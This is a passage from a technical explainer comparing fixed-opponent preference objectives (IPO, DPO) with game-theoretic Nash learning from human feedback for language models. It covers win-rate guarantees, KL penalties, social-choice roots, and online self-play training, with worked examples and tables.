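The data policy is one opponent that IPO's ideal solution can be certain of beating, provided that it is also the reference. Write π\* for the optimum and set π_ref = μ. The untrained model μ scores ½ on the objective, because it ties with itself and pays no penalty. The optimum scores at least as much, so

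P(π\* ≻ μ) ≥ ½ + τ · KL(π\*‖μ).

The rewritten objective from the previous section, τ log Z − τ · KL(π‖π\*), gives the exact figure. Evaluating it at π = μ and at π = π\* and subtracting yields

P(π\* ≻ μ) = ½ + τ · [KL(π\*‖μ) + KL(μ‖π\*)].

In the first A/B/C example at τ = 0.1, the two divergences are 0.363 and 0.672. The inequality guarantees a win rate of at least 53.6%, and the equality gives the 60.4% in the table. If the optimised policy differs from μ, its win rate is therefore above one half.

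Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, write that IPO "only ensures that the learned policy outperforms μ". When π_ref differs from μ, the learned policy may not do even that. The same argument then shows only that π\*'s win rate against μ is at least π_ref's win rate against μ plus the penalty term.

Suppose a developer trains a weak model, π_ref, on pairs written by a stronger one, μ. Judges prefer the good reply to the bad one 90% of the time. μ gives the good reply 90% of the time, and π_ref gives it 10% of the time. At τ = 0.5, the exact optimum of the fixed-opponent objective raises the model's win rate against μ from 18% to 22%, so the trained policy still loses to μ most of the time.

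### When the top response is safe for every μ

What went wrong in the A/B/C example was that B beat A, and A beat C unanimously, but B beat C only 60% of the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* rules this out. It requires an order of the responses such that, whenever i ranks above j and j ranks above k,

P(i ≻ j) ≥ ½, P(j ≻ k) ≥ ½, and P(i ≻ k) ≥ max(P(i ≻ j), P(j ≻ k)).

This condition means that the preference for a better response over a worse one can't weaken as they move further apart in the ranking. Bradley–Terry implies it, because the reward difference between i and k is the sum of the two smaller differences and so is at least as large as either.

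Chen and colleagues prove that under this condition IPO preserves the order for every μ. If i ranks above j, then i does at least as well as j against every response k. When k ranks below both, the condition gives P(i ≻ k) ≥ P(j ≻ k) directly. When k ranks above both, it gives P(k ≻ j) ≥ P(k ≻ i), which is equivalent to the same inequality. When k lies between them or is one of the two, i wins at least half the time and j at most half. So i also does at least as well as j on average, whatever weights μ assigns. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) states the corresponding result for the Borda count, which is the case of uniform μ.

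The top response therefore has the highest average score, and it also beats or ties every other response. As τ falls towards zero, the IPO policy concentrates on the responses with the highest average score, and its exploitability falls to zero. This requires μ to give every response some probability and π_ref to give the top response some probability. If μ produced only C, two other responses could both beat C every time and tie on average, even though one of them always beats the other. When μ covers every response, two responses that tie on average do equally well against every response, so the policy can favour either without becoming more exploitable.

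A language model may be far from this limit. Average scores lie between zero and one, so the closed form can multiply a response's probability by at most exp(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. A reply of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), each with probability one half under π_ref, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ before training. Training could not make it common unless τ were below about 0.014. At larger τ, an opponent that always gives the best reply keeps an advantage over the trained policy, and under strong transitivity no other opponent does better.

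How quickly the advantage shrinks with τ again depends on μ. Consider two good replies with Bradley–Terry rewards of 1 and 0, and many bad ones with a reward of −5. If μ produces each good reply half the time, their average scores differ by 0.23, and at τ = 0.1 IPO multiplies the odds of the better one over the other by 10. If 99% of μ's replies are bad, both good replies nearly always win, their average scores differ by only 0.006, and IPO multiplies the odds by 1.07. Chen and colleagues prove more generally, under a further condition on the preferences, that shifting μ towards higher-ranked responses widens the gaps that IPO learns and so makes the policy less varied. DPO's ideal policy under Bradley–Terry depends on the rewards and not on μ, so it separates the two good replies equally well in both cases.

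### Opponents that choose among μ's own responses

The remaining guarantees need no transitivity. They apply to any policy π with a known win rate against μ, however the developer trained it.

If π beats μ 90% of the time, at most 20% of μ's responses can beat π at least half the time, because any more would lift μ's win rate above 10%. To beat π, an opponent has to give such responses much more often than μ does.

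Suppose an opponent π' gives no response more than C times as often as μ does. Its win rate against π is an average over its own responses, so

P(π' ≻ π) = sum over y of π'(y) · P(y ≻ π) ≤ C · sum over y of μ(y) · P(y ≻ π) = C · P(μ ≻ π).

The opponent beats π at most C times as often as μ does. In the extreme example above, the opponent always gives B, which is 100 times as often as μ gives it, so the opponent wins 100% of the time while μ wins 1.5%.

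C is small for an opponent that returns the best of n samples from μ (*best-of-n sampling*). The opponent can return a response y only if y is among the n samples, which has probability at most n · μ(y), so C is at most n. If π beats μ 90% of the time, it is guaranteed to beat best-of-4 at least 60% of the time and best-of-5 at least 50% of the time. There is no guarantee when n is 10 or more.

A different argument gives a better bound. Whichever response the opponent selects, π's win rate against it is at least its lowest win rate against any of the n draws. Win rates lie between zero and one, so the lowest of them is at least their product. The draws are independent, and averaging over them gives

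P(π ≻ best-of-n from μ) ≥ P(π ≻ μ)ⁿ.

The bound is 66% at n = 4 and 35% at n = 10. It holds for any way of choosing among the samples, including one designed to beat π. No general bound can be tighter, because equality holds when 10% of μ's responses always beat π and the rest never do.

The table compares both bounds with a case in which π is the best of nine samples from μ and all judges agree on one ranking without ties. This policy beats μ exactly 90% of the time and beats best-of-n with probability 9/(9 + n).

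| Samples drawn by the opponent | Guarantee from coverage | Guarantee from the product | Actual rate if π is the best of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 60% | 66% | 69% |
| 6 | 40% | 53% | 60% |
| 10 | none | 35% | 47% |
| 64 | none | 0.1% | 12% |

For larger n, the guarantee of at least a tie requires a win rate against μ of 95.8% for n = 16 and 98.9% for n = 64. Both bounds also hold for win rates averaged over prompts, so a developer can apply them to a published figure. The product bound holds after averaging because raising a number to the nth power is a convex operation, so the average of the nth powers is at least the nth power of the average.

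These guarantees are much weaker against an opponent that draws several samples from π, because π only ties with a single sample from itself. At n = 4, the product bound is 6%, well below the 20% that follows from the earlier n/(n + 1) formula.

Coverage also applies to trained opponents. If a rival started from μ and followed the closed form with penalty strength τ', C is at most exp(1/τ'). For τ' = 1 that is 2.7, so a policy that wins 90% of the time against μ is guaranteed to win at least 73% of the time against the rival. For τ' = 0.5 the guarantee drops to 26%, and for τ' = 0.1 there is no guarantee.

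The largest ratio can be a harsh measure if an opponent gives only a few rare responses much more often than μ. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, use the average of π'(y)/μ(y) over the opponent's own responses instead, with their starting model in the role of μ. Call this average C̄. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum above gives

P(π' ≻ π) ≤ √(C̄ · P(μ ≻ π)).

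If π has a 90% win rate against μ and C̄ = 2, the bound guarantees π a win rate of at least 55% against the opponents it covers. To cover every possible opponent, Hosseini and colleagues use the largest possible value of C̄, which is one divided by the probability of μ's rarest response. This value is 3 when μ chooses uniformly among three replies and 100 in the extreme example. A language model's rarest responses have probabilities so close to zero that the value is far too large for the bound to be informative.

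### Opponents close to μ

An opponent that sometimes writes something μ never writes has an infinite C, even if it does so only once in a thousand replies. *Total variation distance* handles this case. It is half the sum of |π'(y) − μ(y)| over all responses, which equals the amount of probability one would have to move to turn μ into π'.

The difference between π's win rates against the two opponents is

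P(π ≻ μ) − P(π ≻ π') = sum over y of (μ(y) − π'(y)) · P(π ≻ y).

Each P(π ≻ y) lies between zero and one. The sum is therefore largest if π always beats the responses that μ gives more often and never beats those that π' gives more often, and in that case it equals the total variation distance. So

P(π ≻ π') ≥ P(π ≻ μ) − TV(μ, π').

A step in a proof by Hosseini and colleagues uses the same reasoning with a bound twice as large, which is valid but looser than necessary. With the tighter bound, a policy that beats μ 90% of the time wins at least 70% of the time against any opponent that differs from μ in a fifth of its replies, whatever those replies are. If the opponent differs in up to two fifths of its replies, the policy still wins at least half the time.

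Few separately developed models will be this close to μ. Pinsker's inequality ensures a distance of at most 0.4 only when KL(π'‖μ) is at most 0.32. Divergence adds up over a reply, so an average of 0.01 per token comes to 1 over 100 tokens, which allows a distance of 0.71 and lowers the guarantee to 19%. The bound is useful for a lightly edited copy of μ or for μ with a slightly different sampling setting.

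### When the policy cannot take every form

The transitivity guarantee assumed that the policy could put its probability on any response. Real networks use the same parameters for all prompts and have limited capacity, so training searches a restricted class of policies and the guarantee no longer holds. The bounds for best-of-n sampling and for opponents near μ still hold, because they use only the measured win rate. The guarantee against μ also holds if π_ref = μ and the class contains μ.

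A policy that beats μ can still lose to another policy, as an example from Munos and colleagues, based on a classic puzzle about dice, shows. The responses are the numbers 1 to 9, and judges always prefer the larger of two. Three policies each pick at random from three numbers: the first from 2, 4 and 9, the second from 1, 6 and 8, and the third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The policies form a cycle even though the responses have a perfect ranking. If μ were the second policy and a developer could choose only among these three and mixtures of them, the unpenalised objective would select the first, which loses to the third.

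When the class of policies is restricted, the policy with the highest average reward may also not be the one that wins most often, even if Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Munos and colleagues consider three responses with rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2. The second beats the first 90% of the time, the third beats the first two times in three, and the second beats the third 9 times in 11. An unrestricted policy should always give the second. Suppose, however, that the policy must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. One natural candidate always gives the third response, for an average reward of log 2 = 0.69. Another gives the first two thirds of the time and the second one third, for an average of (log 9)/3 = 0.73. The mixed policy has the higher average reward, but it loses to the other about 50.5% of the time.

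Maximising reward selects the mixture. But the third response beats the mixture with probability

⅔ · ⅔ + ⅓ · 2/11 = 50/99,

which is just over one half. The policy with the higher reward loses, because its occasional excellent reply raises its average reward by more than it raises its chance of winning. Such a constraint need not be explicit. Munos and colleagues point out that a strong KL penalty on the choice between the first two responses, towards a two-to-one ratio, would have nearly the same effect.

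A margin of one percentage point hardly matters in practice, but the margin grows as the rewards spread further apart. For example, if the three responses have rewards of −2, 10 and 0, and the policy must give the first four times as often as the second, the mixture of those two has an average reward of 0.4. That is higher than the third response's reward of 0, but the mixture still loses to the third response 70–30.

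Maximising the win rate against μ avoids some of these mistakes, because a response's win rate cannot exceed 100%, however high its reward. In the example with rewards of −2, 10 and 0 and a uniform μ, the third response has a win rate of 0.46 and the mixture has 0.33, so IPO's objective correctly selects the third response. In the original example, again with a uniform μ, the mixture has a win rate of 0.454 and the third response has 0.449, so the objective makes the same mistake as reward maximisation.

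In that example, the uniform μ lies outside the restricted class. If μ had been a blend of the two candidates, the third response would have scored higher, since it beats the mixture and ties with itself. A μ outside the class can also cause much larger losses, for example when a small model trains on the output of a stronger one. Suppose every response from μ has a reward of 5. The small model can adopt either a steady policy, whose replies always have a reward of 0, or an erratic one, whose replies have a reward of 10 one time in five and −5 otherwise. The steady policy beats μ less than 1% of the time and the erratic one beats it 20% of the time, so the fixed-opponent objective selects the erratic policy, even though the steady policy beats it 79% of the time in a direct comparison.

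## What does a game-theoretic objective guarantee instead?

A game-theoretic objective has no fixed opponent and selects the policy with the highest worst-case win rate. Without a KL penalty, that policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every other policy, whatever form the preferences take. With a penalty, this is guaranteed only against opponents at least as close to π_ref as the selected policy is, and the policy can lose to opponents further away. Like the earlier results, these guarantees assume exact preferences.

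### Maximising the worst case

Munos and colleagues call their approach Nash learning from human feedback. Its objective is

choose π to maximise the minimum over π' of P(π ≻ π').

This describes a game in which two players pick policies π and π'. The first receives P(π ≻ π') and the second receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'). No policy's worst-case win rate can exceed one half, and it is not obvious that any policy reaches one half, since each reply in the rock, paper and scissors example loses 70–30 to another.

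Let v be the highest worst-case win rate that any policy has:

v = max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

Now reverse the order, so that the first player sees the opponent's policy before choosing. Because P(π ≻ π') = 1 − P(π' ≻ π), the first player's payoff becomes

min over π' of max over π of P(π ≻ π') = 1 − max over π' of min over π of P(π' ≻ π) = 1 − v.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, shows that the order makes no difference when the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. A win rate meets this condition because it is an average over both players' responses. Therefore v = 1 − v, so v = ½. Any policy π\* that attains the maximum satisfies P(π\* ≻ π') ≥ ½ for every π'. If both players use π\*, neither gains by switching, so the pair (π\*, π\*) is a Nash equilibrium.

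The proof assumes neither the Bradley–Terry model nor transitive preferences, but it needs policies that can randomise. For rock, paper and scissors, the Nash policy gives each reply a third of the time. For the A/B/C preferences with a Condorcet winner, it always gives that winner, B.

### Older versions of the same idea

Social choice theorists had already studied this solution as a way to run elections. The margin of candidate x over candidate y is the share of voters who prefer x minus the share who prefer y, which equals 2P(x ≻ y) − 1. A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over candidates whose expected margin against every candidate is at least zero, which is equivalent to winning at least half the time.

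Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, trace the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and, independently, Fishburn in 1984. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, add that Kreweras proposed a majoritarian version, which uses the winner of each pairwise contest but ignores the margin. The two versions can give different policies. Suppose judges prefer paper to rock 90% of the time, scissors to paper 60% of the time, and rock to scissors 60% of the time. The majoritarian version gives each reply a third of the time, and loses 60–40 to a policy that always gives paper. The version with margins gives scissors two thirds of the time and the others a sixth each, and ties with every policy. Nash learning from human feedback corresponds to the version with margins.

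Brandl and colleagues also prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule, within a broad class, that meets two consistency conditions. First, if two groups of voters each choose the same lottery, the combined group must be able to choose it too. Second, adding near-copies of one candidate must not change the other candidates' probabilities, and the copies must divide their combined probability as they would in an election among themselves.

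Ranking replies by their average score against a uniform μ violates the second condition. In the A/B/C example, IPO ranks A first when μ is uniform over the three replies. If we add three rewordings of B that judges treat as equal to it, C's share of μ falls from a third to a sixth. IPO then ranks B and its rewordings first, because A ranks first only when C's share is above 20%. The Nash policy gives all the probability to B or its rewordings in both cases.

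*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) brought the idea into machine learning. In a duelling-bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes which one wins. Most earlier work assumed a Condorcet winner. The paper replaced it with the *von Neumann winner*, a randomised choice that beats or ties every option, and extended this to a restricted class of policies by randomising over the policies.

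That extension resolves the dice example, in which three policies each pick from three numbers and form a cycle. Choosing one of the three policies at random for each prompt produces every number from 1 to 9 equally often, and this mixture ties with all three. But a single network of limited size may be unable to reproduce the mixture, and each of the three policies alone still loses to another. When the policy class is restricted, the guarantee also applies only to the average over prompts, so the mixture may lose on some prompts.

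*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses the older name *minimax winner* and assumes that the policy class contains the average of any two of its policies, so a single policy can stand in for a mixture. The paper contrasts the minimax winner with the "Copeland winner", which it associates with reward models and DPO. However, its formula for the Copeland winner adds up preference margins, which in standard terminology defines a Borda winner. The Borda reading agrees with the earlier result that DPO ranks responses by average score.

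A Nash policy can consist of a single response only if that response beats or ties every other. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three candidates but 59% with 50. Language models have far more than 50 possible responses, though the simulated voters may not resemble people judging text. Brandl and colleagues also cite simulations with up to 30 candidates in which maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four on average.

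### Adding the KL penalty

Munos and colleagues also add the KL penalty, partly to keep the solution near a policy known to be safe. In the penalised game, one player chooses π to maximise, and the other chooses π' to minimise,

P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π‖π_ref) + τ · KL(π'‖π_ref).

Both players incur a penalty for moving away from π_ref. Munos and colleagues prove that for every positive τ, this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π\*. Without the penalty, the game can have several equilibria, for example when judges are indifferent between two responses.

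At the equilibrium, π\* is the best policy against an opponent that also uses π\*. Holding the opponent fixed makes its penalty a constant, so the problem reduces to the fixed-opponent objective with π\* in place of μ. The closed form from IPO therefore applies:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π\*)/τ) / Z.

π\* appears on both sides of this equation, so we have to solve for it and can't evaluate it directly. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, an established game theory concept in which players choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one.

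The equation also gives the exact win rate against any opponent. Taking logarithms,

P(y ≻ π\*) = τ log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z.

Average this over responses from π\*. The left-hand side is one half, so τ log Z = ½ − τ · KL(π\*‖π_ref). Now average it over responses from an opponent π' instead. The logarithm averages to KL(π'‖π_ref) − KL(π'‖π\*). Subtracting the result from one gives

P(π\* ≻ π') = ½ + τ · KL(π\*‖π_ref) − τ · KL(π'‖π_ref) + τ · KL(π'‖π\*).

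This formula also implies that the solution is unique. If two policies solved the equation, each would have a win rate of this form against the other. The two win rates must add up to one, so the KL divergences between the two policies must be zero.

Since the last term is never negative, dropping it leaves a lower bound:

P(π\* ≻ π') ≥ ½ + τ · KL(π\*‖π_ref) − τ · KL(π'‖π_ref).

### What the penalty costs

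No opponent that is at least as close to π_ref as π\* is can beat π\*. π_ref itself is one such opponent, and against it the exact formula for π\*'s win rate becomes ½ + τ · [KL(π\*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π\*)]. IPO's guarantee against μ has the same form when π_ref = μ.

The guarantee falls by τ for each extra unit of the opponent's KL divergence from π_ref. The best of n samples from π_ref produces any response at most n times as often as π_ref does, so its divergence is at most log n. At τ = 0.01, π\* is therefore guaranteed to win at least 45.8% of comparisons with the best of 64 samples. By comparison, a 90% win rate against μ guaranteed only 0.1% against the best of 64 samples from μ. At τ = 0.1, the guarantee for the penalised Nash policy is only 8%, which has little practical use.

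For an opponent that always gives one response y, as the strongest does, the exact formula simplifies, and the exploitability of π\* is

τ · [the largest value of log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) − KL(π\*‖π_ref)].

The response whose probability training raised most, relative to π_ref, is therefore the one that beats the trained policy most often. It can win almost every comparison. Suppose one response always beats every other, the others all tie, and π_ref gives the winning response with probability 10⁻³⁰. At τ = 0.1, the penalised Nash policy multiplies the odds of that response by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 150, so it still almost never gives it and nearly always loses to an opponent that always does. IPO's solution has the same weakness here, and with either objective τ must fall below about 0.007 before the response becomes common. If π_ref never gives a response, any policy that uses it has infinite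 KL divergence from π_ref, so the bound gives no guarantee against that policy.

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) states that the penalised equilibrium no longer has the 50% guarantee. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) says that the Nash policy wins at least half the time if the KL terms are negligible. Whether they are negligible depends partly on the opponent's distance from π_ref, which the developer does not control. The objective penalises its imagined opponent for that distance, but a competitor's model is not subject to that penalty.

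The same difficulty affects reported duality gaps. Zhang and colleagues include the KL terms in their gap, so π\* has a gap of zero by definition, even if another policy beats it under plain win rates. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call this difference an "unavoidable bias" of penalised methods when the gap is measured in the original game.

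### The three replies under both objectives

The table compares the two objectives for the A/B/C preferences, in which B beats each of the others 60% of the time. Both μ and π_ref are uniform.

| Penalty strength τ | Nash policy's shares of A, B, C | Nash: win rate against μ | IPO: win rate against μ | Nash: worst case | IPO: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40%, 39%, 21% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
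| 0.25 | 40%, 46%, 14% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 31%, 64%, 5% | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Towards 0 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With a strong penalty, the Nash and IPO policies are almost the same because both stay close to π_ref. They differ more as the penalty weakens. At τ = 0.1, the Nash policy is (0.306, 0.643, 0.051). Compared with the IPO policy, its win rate is three percentage points lower against μ and three points higher against its worst opponent, which always gives B. It beats the IPO policy in 52% of direct comparisons.

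The policies differ because their opponents give C at different rates. If an opponent gives C with probability c, B's average score minus A's is 0.1 − 0.5c. Under IPO, c stays at one third throughout training, so A leads by 0.067. In the penalised game, the opponent also learns to avoid C, so c is 0.051 at equilibrium and B leads by 0.074.

The lower bound guarantees the Nash policy a 42% win rate against B. The policy actually wins 46.4% of the time, because the bound omits τ · KL(π'‖π\*), which is 0.044 here.

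### One half is a floor

The Nash policy maximises its worst-case win rate, so it can miss large wins against weak opponents. In the extreme example from the previous section, where μ gives C 98% of the time, the unpenalised IPO policy beats μ 98.5% of the time but always loses to B. The unpenalised Nash policy always gives B. No policy beats it, but it beats μ only 51.5% of the time.

With π_ref = μ and τ = 0.1, the Nash policy gives A 29% of the time, B 12% and C 60%. It beats μ 64% of the time, compared with 78% for IPO. Its worst case is now an opponent that always gives A, which it beats 26% of the time. IPO's worst-case win rate is 21%. At this penalty, choosing the Nash policy over IPO lowers the win rate against μ by 14 percentage points and raises the worst-case win rate by 5, but the policy is still easy to beat.

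The unpenalised Nash policy can do no better than tie against some opponents. If it sometimes gives a response y, it wins exactly half the time against a policy that always gives y. This is because its win rate against each of its own responses is at least one half, and those win rates average one half because the policy ties with itself, so each must be exactly one half. In the cyclic example where μ gives rock half the time, IPO's choice of paper beats μ 55% of the time, while the Nash policy only ties with μ. Munos and colleagues describe the Nash policy as producing responses "preferred over" those of any competitor, but their definition counts a tie as being preferred. Cai and colleagues use the more precise term "non-domination".

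### The two objectives compared

| | Fixed-opponent objective | Max-min objective |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | μ, fixed before training | The policy that does best against π, after any penalty |
| Solution with a penalty | Closed form, using each response's average score against μ | Fixed point, using each response's average score against π\* |
| Dependence on μ | μ affects both the ranking and the gaps | None, unless μ is also π_ref or limits what the data reveal |
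| Guarantee without a penalty | At least ½ against μ | At least ½ against every policy |
| Guarantee with a penalty | At least ½ against μ, if π_ref = μ | At least ½ + τ · KL(π\*‖π_ref) − τ · KL(π'‖π_ref) against π' |
| Preference data needed | Labelled pairs drawn from μ | Preferences between any responses that π\* or a strong rival might give |

Without a penalty, the objectives agree if a Condorcet winner also has the single highest average score against μ. Under strong stochastic transitivity, a Condorcet winner does have that score when μ gives every response a positive probability.

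With only two possible replies, the objectives agree at every τ. If judges prefer the first reply with probability ½ + δ, its average score exceeds the other's by δ against any opponent, so replacing μ with π\* does not change the solution. The email example therefore has the same solution under both objectives. More generally, the objectives agree at every τ when each preference probability equals one half plus the difference between the two replies' scores.

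Bradley–Terry preferences do not usually have that form, so the two objectives have different solutions once a penalty is added, even when their unpenalised solutions match. In the earlier example, two good replies have rewards of 1 and 0, and many bad ones have a reward of −5. If μ and π_ref are the same policy, which gives bad replies 99% of the time and splits the rest equally between the good ones, then at τ = 0.1 the Nash policy gives the better good reply 3.6 times as often as the other, compared with 1.07 times for IPO. The gap is larger under the Nash policy because its opponent also gives good replies more than half the time. The Nash policy gives the best reply 43% of the time, compared with 30% under IPO, but it also gives slightly more bad replies, 45% compared with 41%.

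The objectives can also respond differently to a change in the population of judges. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three types of judge. Each type has a preference about only one pair and is indifferent about the others. The first type always prefers response 2 to 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of judges, the unpenalised Nash policy gives responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. Response 1 has the highest average score against a uniform μ, although it loses to response 2 in 65% of comparisons. If the shares change to 36%, 32% and 32%, the Nash probabilities become 32%, 32% and 36%, while response 2 replaces response 1 as the one with the highest average score.

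Nash policies do not always change this smoothly. With two responses and no penalty, the Nash policy switches from always giving one to always giving the other as soon as the majority changes. When judges are evenly split, a tiny error can therefore cause this switch, which is the same sensitivity that Swamy and colleagues criticise in reward models.

The two objectives also need different information about preferences. With 1,000 possible responses, IPO's solution depends on 1,000 average scores, while the equilibrium can depend on all 499,500 pairwise probabilities. Munos and colleagues propose learning these probabilities with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y'). With enough data and a flexible enough model, the estimate for a pair that appears in the data does not depend on how often it appears, whereas a fitted Bradley–Terry reward generally does depend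 on how often pairs appear. If the data never compare A with C, the model has to extrapolate that preference from other pairs, and the equilibrium may depend on the result. A dataset collected from μ before training can easily lack such comparisons, because π\* and its strongest rivals may often give responses that μ rarely gives.

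## Can the same loss be made to find the equilibrium?

The IPO loss can lead to the penalised Nash policy if both responses in each training pair come from the current policy instead of μ, because the gradient is then zero only at the penalised Nash policy. Training may still fail to get there, because a policy that trains against itself with large updates can circle the equilibrium. The change also removes IPO's main convenience, since training now needs new responses and a judge to compare them.

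### Taking both responses from the current policy

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues made this change in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) and called the method online IPO. At each update, the current policy π generates two responses to a prompt and a judge compares them. The loss is still (d(y_w) − d(y_l) − 1/(2τ))², where d(y) is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). A stop-gradient treats the two responses as fixed data, so the gradient does not account for how changing π also changes which responses it generates.

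The stop-gradient affects the result because the minimum loss is lower for pairs with a clear winner. Without it, gradients through the sampling would favour policies that produce more of these pairs. In the email example at τ = 0.1, online IPO settles at 95% polite replies. Minimising the same loss without the stop-gradient gives about 78%, because a policy that keeps writing blunt replies produces more pairs with a clear winner.

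With pairs from a fixed μ, the IPO loss is lowest at the closed-form solution given earlier. In online training the current policy takes the place of μ, so the gradient is zero only if π is already the solution for its own samples:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z.

This is the equation for the penalised Nash policy, and it has exactly one solution. The original data policy no longer appears in it.

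The argument assumes a tabular policy that assigns some probability to every response π_ref can produce. A policy that almost always gives one response rarely samples anything else to compare, so its gradient is also close to zero, even if it is far from the equilibrium. Training can stall there for a long time.

### The same gradient as self-play

In *self-play*, a policy takes gradient steps to raise its win rate against a frozen copy of itself, minus the KL penalty. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the expected update of online IPO points in the same direction during training, even when the policy is a neural network.

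The proof starts from a single pair. Write h for d(y) − d(y'). Averaged over the judge's label, the loss is

h² − (2P(y ≻ y') − 1) · h/τ + a constant.

With the pair held fixed, the gradient is (2/τ) · [τh − (P(y ≻ y') − ½)] times the gradient of h. Both responses come from π, so swapping them changes nothing on average, and the terms for y and y' make equal contributions. Any constant multiplied by the gradient of log π(y) also averages to zero over responses from π, because probabilities always add up to one. The average gradient is therefore

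−(4/τ) · average over y from π of [P(y ≻ π) − τ · d(y)] · ∇log π(y).

This is the gradient of the self-play payoff multiplied by −4/τ. The minus sign appears because training lowers a loss but raises a payoff. Dividing by τ makes updates larger when τ is small, and Calandriello and colleagues remove this dependence by, in effect, multiplying the loss by τ in their code.

The two methods can still differ in noise. Online IPO adjusts the probabilities of both responses in a pair, whereas the usual self-play estimate adjusts only one. Calandriello and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the two-sided estimate to have lower variance, but whether that condition holds depends on the network and the preferences.

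Neither result proves that training reaches the Nash policy. Calandriello and colleagues call that policy the "minimiser" of the online objective, but the loss changes with every update, so training does not descend a fixed function. Training stays at the equilibrium if it starts there, but from any other policy it may approach the equilibrium, circle it or move away.

### Online DPO has a different stationary point

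DPO can also train on pairs from the current policy, which is called online DPO. Calandriello and colleagues show that the stationary point of online DPO generally differs from the penalised Nash policy. With two responses, the two policies are the same only if judges are evenly split between the responses. When Bradley–Terry holds, the ordinary RLHF policy is a stationary point of both online and offline DPO.

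With two responses, online DPO differs from online IPO only in having a weaker effective penalty, as in offline training. In the email example at τ = 0.5, the penalised Nash policy is polite 65% of the time, while online DPO's stationary policy is polite 94% of the time. Online IPO would reach 94% if τ were lowered to about 0.11.

With more responses, taking the pairs from the current policy can change DPO's ranking. The condition derived earlier for DPO becomes

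average over y' from π of σ(s(y) − s(y')) = P(y ≻ π),

where s is the implied reward, so DPO now ranks responses by their average score against π. For the A/B/C preferences at τ = 0.5, offline DPO with a uniform μ puts A first. Solving the online condition numerically gives A 34%, B 60% and C 6%, close to the penalised Nash policy at τ = 0.1.

This similarity holds more generally when the penalty is weak. As τ falls towards zero, any response that keeps a positive probability must have an implied reward close to zero, and no response can have one much above zero. The left-hand side is then at most about one half for every response, so no response beats the policy. Any stationary points of online DPO therefore also approach unpenalised Nash policies, although they differ from the penalised Nash policy at any given τ.

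### Repeated best responses can cycle

An obvious way to repeat IPO is to train a policy against μ, use the result as the next μ, and start again. In the 70–30 game of rock, paper, scissors with no penalty, the best responses go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each policy beats its predecessor 70% of the time and loses to its successor just as often, so the hundredth version would be as easy to beat as the first. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one would still see a clear improvement every round.

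Choosing at random among three consecutive policies, however, gives each reply a third of the time, which is the Nash policy. *Average convergence* means that such a mixture of all the policies so far approaches the equilibrium, and *last-iterate convergence* means that the newest policy does. Using the mixture exactly requires keeping every network and choosing one at random for each prompt, which Munos and colleagues point out is resource-intensive for language models. Their Nash-EMA algorithm averages the networks' parameters instead, but the resulting network does not generally produce the average of the policies' probabilities.

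Averaging the policies produced by repeated best responses can also fail to find the equilibrium. In the earlier game, where paper beats rock 90% of the time and the other two contests are 60–40, repeated best responses still visit the three replies equally often, but an equal mixture of them loses 60–40 to paper.

*Fictitious play*, an algorithm from the 1950s, corrects this by responding each time to the average of all earlier policies. Another approach is to limit the algorithm's *regret*, which is how much more the best single policy would have won in total against the same sequence of opponents. In self-play, each policy scores one half against itself, and regret per round equals the exploitability of the average policy. A *no-regret* algorithm ensures that regret per round goes to zero, so the average approaches a Nash policy. In the unequal game above, the regret of repeated best responses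 stays at 0.1 per round.

A strong enough KL penalty towards a fixed π_ref can stop the cycling. For the 70–30 game with a uniform π_ref, a calculation for policies close to uniform shows that each round of repeated IPO multiplies the distance from the Nash policy by about 0.115/τ, so the policy converges if τ is above 0.115. At τ = 0.1 it does not converge, as shown by these figures for a policy that starts out favouring rock.

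| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 31% | 51% | 19% |
| 2 | 16% | 39% | 45% |
| 3 | 35% | 17% | 48% |
| 4 | 56% | 23% | 21% |

After four rounds the policy favours rock again, and more strongly than at the start.

### Mixing the opponent with the reference policy

Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, uses smaller updates and a milder opponent. (MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that limit how far each update can move.) The opponent is a *geometric mixture* of the current policy π_t and the reference policy. With learning rate η, it is

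m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ),

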